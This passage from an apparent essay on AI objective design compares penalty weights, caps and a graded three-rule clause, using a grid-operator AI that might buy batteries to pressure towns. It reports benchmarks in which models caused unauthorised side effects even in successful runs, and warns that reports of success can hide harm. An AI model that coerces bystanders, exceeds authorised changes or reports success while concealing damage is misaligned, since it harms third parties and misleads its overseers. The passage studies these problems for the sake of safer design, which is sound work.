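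Sometimes no weight on a penalty can compensate for a poor measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized by the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Increasing the penalty's weight would not correct that choice and would only lead the AI to shut the plant down.

Too high a weight has a similar effect on the grid. At a weight of 40, the AI spares the towns 200 a year but leaves everyone with an expected failure cost 7,000 higher than it needs to be. The agents Turner and colleagues tested also stopped finishing their task once the weight exceeded 1. Finishing ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal, and the penalty for losing that ability was larger than the reward for finishing.

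Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the safe range. A designer who tried 80, 40 and 0 on the grid would see the AI buy nothing at 80 and 40, then make the large purchase at 0. The range also changes with the stakes. If a failure cost 3,000,000 instead of 1,000,000, the AI would make the small purchase only at weights between 30 and 105, so at 20 it would make the large one.

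*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically. After each decision, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the tolerated average and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 2 and α = 0.05, a weight of 20 rises to 21.9 after a fully harmful decision and falls to 19.9 after a harmless one. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. But the method's guarantee covers the average over many decisions, and the weight rises only after harm has happened, so it would be little help to a town that has already sold its generator.

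A cap is simpler than a weight. If no town may lose more than 25 a year, the AI can make the small purchase but not the large one, the same result as a weight between 10 and 35. The cap stays the same when the cost of a failure changes. It also protects each town separately, whereas a weighted total treats a loss of 300 to one town the same as a loss of 30 to each of ten towns. If ten copies of the AI share the purchases, the cap has to cover their combined effect.

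The drafter also has to say whether the cap applies to a town's bill or to the cost of its own supply. If it applies to the bill, the AI can make the large purchase and pay each town 5 a year, 50 in all. Every town then joins the grid and is only 25 worse off, but its own supply still costs 190. If the cap applies to the cost of a town's own supply, the AI has to bring that cost down to 125, which takes a subsidy of 65 per town, or 650 in all.

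A cap is also rigid. If a failure cost a hundred times as much, the extra batteries would save 100,000 a year, but an absolute cap would still forbid them. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the AI should ask its designer for guidance. A cap can work the same way, by requiring the AI to stop and get approval.

### A graded clause

Instead of choosing between intent, foresight and effects, a drafter can attach a different consequence to each. For the grid, the clause could begin with the intent rule already drafted and add two more:

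1. The AI must give no credit for changes to a town's own supply, or to its cost, when it compares plans.
2. If a reasonable forecast would show that a plan will avoidably raise the cost of a town's own supply by more than 25 a year, the AI must not carry out the plan until an independent reviewer accepts the operator's justification. The operator must show that no less harmful plan would achieve the benefit, and that the benefit outweighs the remaining pressure.
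3. The operator must monitor what the towns' own supply costs. If it rises by more than 25 because of the AI, and no reasonable forecast would have shown this, the operator must repair the damage.

Parts of this have precedents. The Model Penal Code grades fault, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument uses a test of aim, and path-specific objectives offer a way to build such a test into an AI. The demand for a justification comes from Valentini, and the search for less harmful plans from the doctrine of double effect. The distinction between object and effect in competition law is not a precedent, since it concerns proof of harm. The rest is inference from the grid example, including the limit of 25, the independent reviewer and the way the three rules fit together. The reviewer keeps the operator from judging its own plans.

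If the AI buys the extra batteries to make the towns join, it breaks the first rule, however much money the purchase would save. The aim may be hard to prove, but the purchase would also fail under the second rule, because its only benefit comes from the pressure.

The first rule may be too strict in one respect. The AI could make the small purchase and pay each town 11 a year to join, which would leave the towns' other options as they were. But it would pay them only because it counted their joining in the plan's favor, which the rule forbids. A drafter could let the operator make such an offer openly, as long as no town's own supply becomes more expensive as a result.

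If the extra batteries make the grid safer by themselves and the AI predicts that the towns will join, the second rule applies. The operator can stay within the limit by spending 650 a year on a subsidy that lowers the price of local supply to 125. The towns would then stay local, since joining costs 130. The batteries save 1,000, so the plan is worthwhile if they cost less than 350 a year. If they cost 400, the AI should keep to the small purchase unless the reviewer accepts a reason for letting the towns bear more of the cost, such as that they already owe a contribution to the grid's safety.

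The second rule still applies if the AI has no model of the towns, because a reasonable forecast would have included them. The operator has broken the rule by going ahead without approval, and gains nothing by keeping information about the towns from the AI.

The third rule matters when the forecast could not have helped, perhaps because the towns had kept their use of batteries secret. In that case the operator did nothing wrong by buying the batteries. But once monitoring reveals the effect, keeping them is a new decision with a foreseen result, so the operator must justify it under the second rule. Releasing the batteries all at once might endanger the grid, in which case the operator can subsidise the towns until it finds a replacement. If a town has already sold its generator, cheaper batteries will not restore its choice, and the operator has to pay for another generator.

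The monitoring should not rely on the AI's own reports of success. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a 2026 benchmark, 11 leading models carried out 201 office tasks. They caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls harm in a completed task "harmful success" and warns that completion may reassure users and keep them from noticing the damage. Those benchmarks concern unwanted changes to files, data and settings, not pressure on anyone's choices. But damage to bystanders is even easier for an operator to overlook because it happens outside the operator's own systems, so someone has to collect evidence there, such as the towns' electricity bills.
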